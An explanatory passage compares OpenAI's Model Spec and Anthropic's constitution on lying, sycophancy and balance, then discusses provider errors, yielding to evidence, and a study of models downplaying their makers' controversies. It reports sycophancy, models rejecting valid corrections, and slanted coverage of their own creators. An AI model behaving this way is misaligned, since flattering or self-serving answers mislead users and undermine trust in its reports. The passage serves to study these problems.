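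The October 2026 revision keeps these levels and the promise, according to Mowshowitz. It drops most of the detailed guidance on style, which should now follow people's preferences. Approaching questions objectively remains a stronger default. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer such a request from what it thinks they would like to hear. A stored note that the cardiologist favours A could therefore affect the style of an answer but should not make it one-sided.

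The 2025 version of the Spec made even the rule against lying a user-level default, so an explicit instruction could override it. This allowed games and role-play, but it also relied on users not to ask for sincere-sounding falsehoods. OpenAI has since clarified its guidance on how models should handle users' false or unsupported premises, in an August update described in its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

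Anthropic describes *Claude's Constitution* as the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave. The text it released in January 2026 is stricter about lying. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it talks to, including through white lies or misleading impressions created with true statements. The rule applies to sincere assertions, so a persuasive essay written on request doesn't break it. Users can ask for blunter feedback or cruder language. Claude should also be balanced on questions where informed people disagree because of their values or ambiguous evidence, and speak plainly where the evidence is clear, even if the answer is unwelcome. This division is close to the one in the table above.

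Neither document guarantees the behaviour it describes. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Anthropic warns that Claude may fall short of its constitution, and notes that some of its specialized models don't fully fit the document.

### When the provider is wrong

If assistants give every user the same factual answers, every user also gets the provider's mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that the provider is wrong about 5% of claims and the average user is wrong about 30%. An assistant that keeps to the provider's answers then makes far fewer errors than one that agrees with each user. But when it is wrong, someone who checks with a friend's assistant will get the same wrong answer. Agreeing with users would prevent those errors only for people who already knew the correct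 answer.

In 1985, an assistant that gave every doctor the prevailing view would have recommended flecainide, a treatment that killed patients. It would have been safer for the assistant to give the evidence: extra heartbeats predict death, the drug suppresses them, and no large trial had yet counted deaths among the patients who took it. A careful doctor could have noticed that the data on deaths was missing, and the conclusion would have changed for everyone once such a trial reported its results.

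That reply to the objection works only if the assistant yields to better evidence, but training against sycophancy can make models reject valid corrections. The assistant should also yield to the same evidence whoever presents it. If a new trial changes the answer for the cardiologist, it should change the answer for a patient who cites it, and a forged trial should change the answer for neither. Many users can't judge a trial themselves, so showing them the evidence protects them less than it protects the cardiologist. Yielding in one conversation also doesn't change the training label, so developers should record the evidence and date behind each label and review labels that well-informed users repeatedly challenge.

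Providers also have their own interests. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) describes a preregistered test of whether models go easier on their own makers. The researchers used 25 prompt templates to ask models about news stories, with as many about the model's own maker as about other AI companies. Judge models scored the language, content and completeness of each answer from 1 to 5. According to the paper's full title, some systems downplay their creators' controversies more than those of other companies. The test involved no personalization, so every user of such a system could get the same slanted account. People outside the company should decide the labels for claims about the provider.
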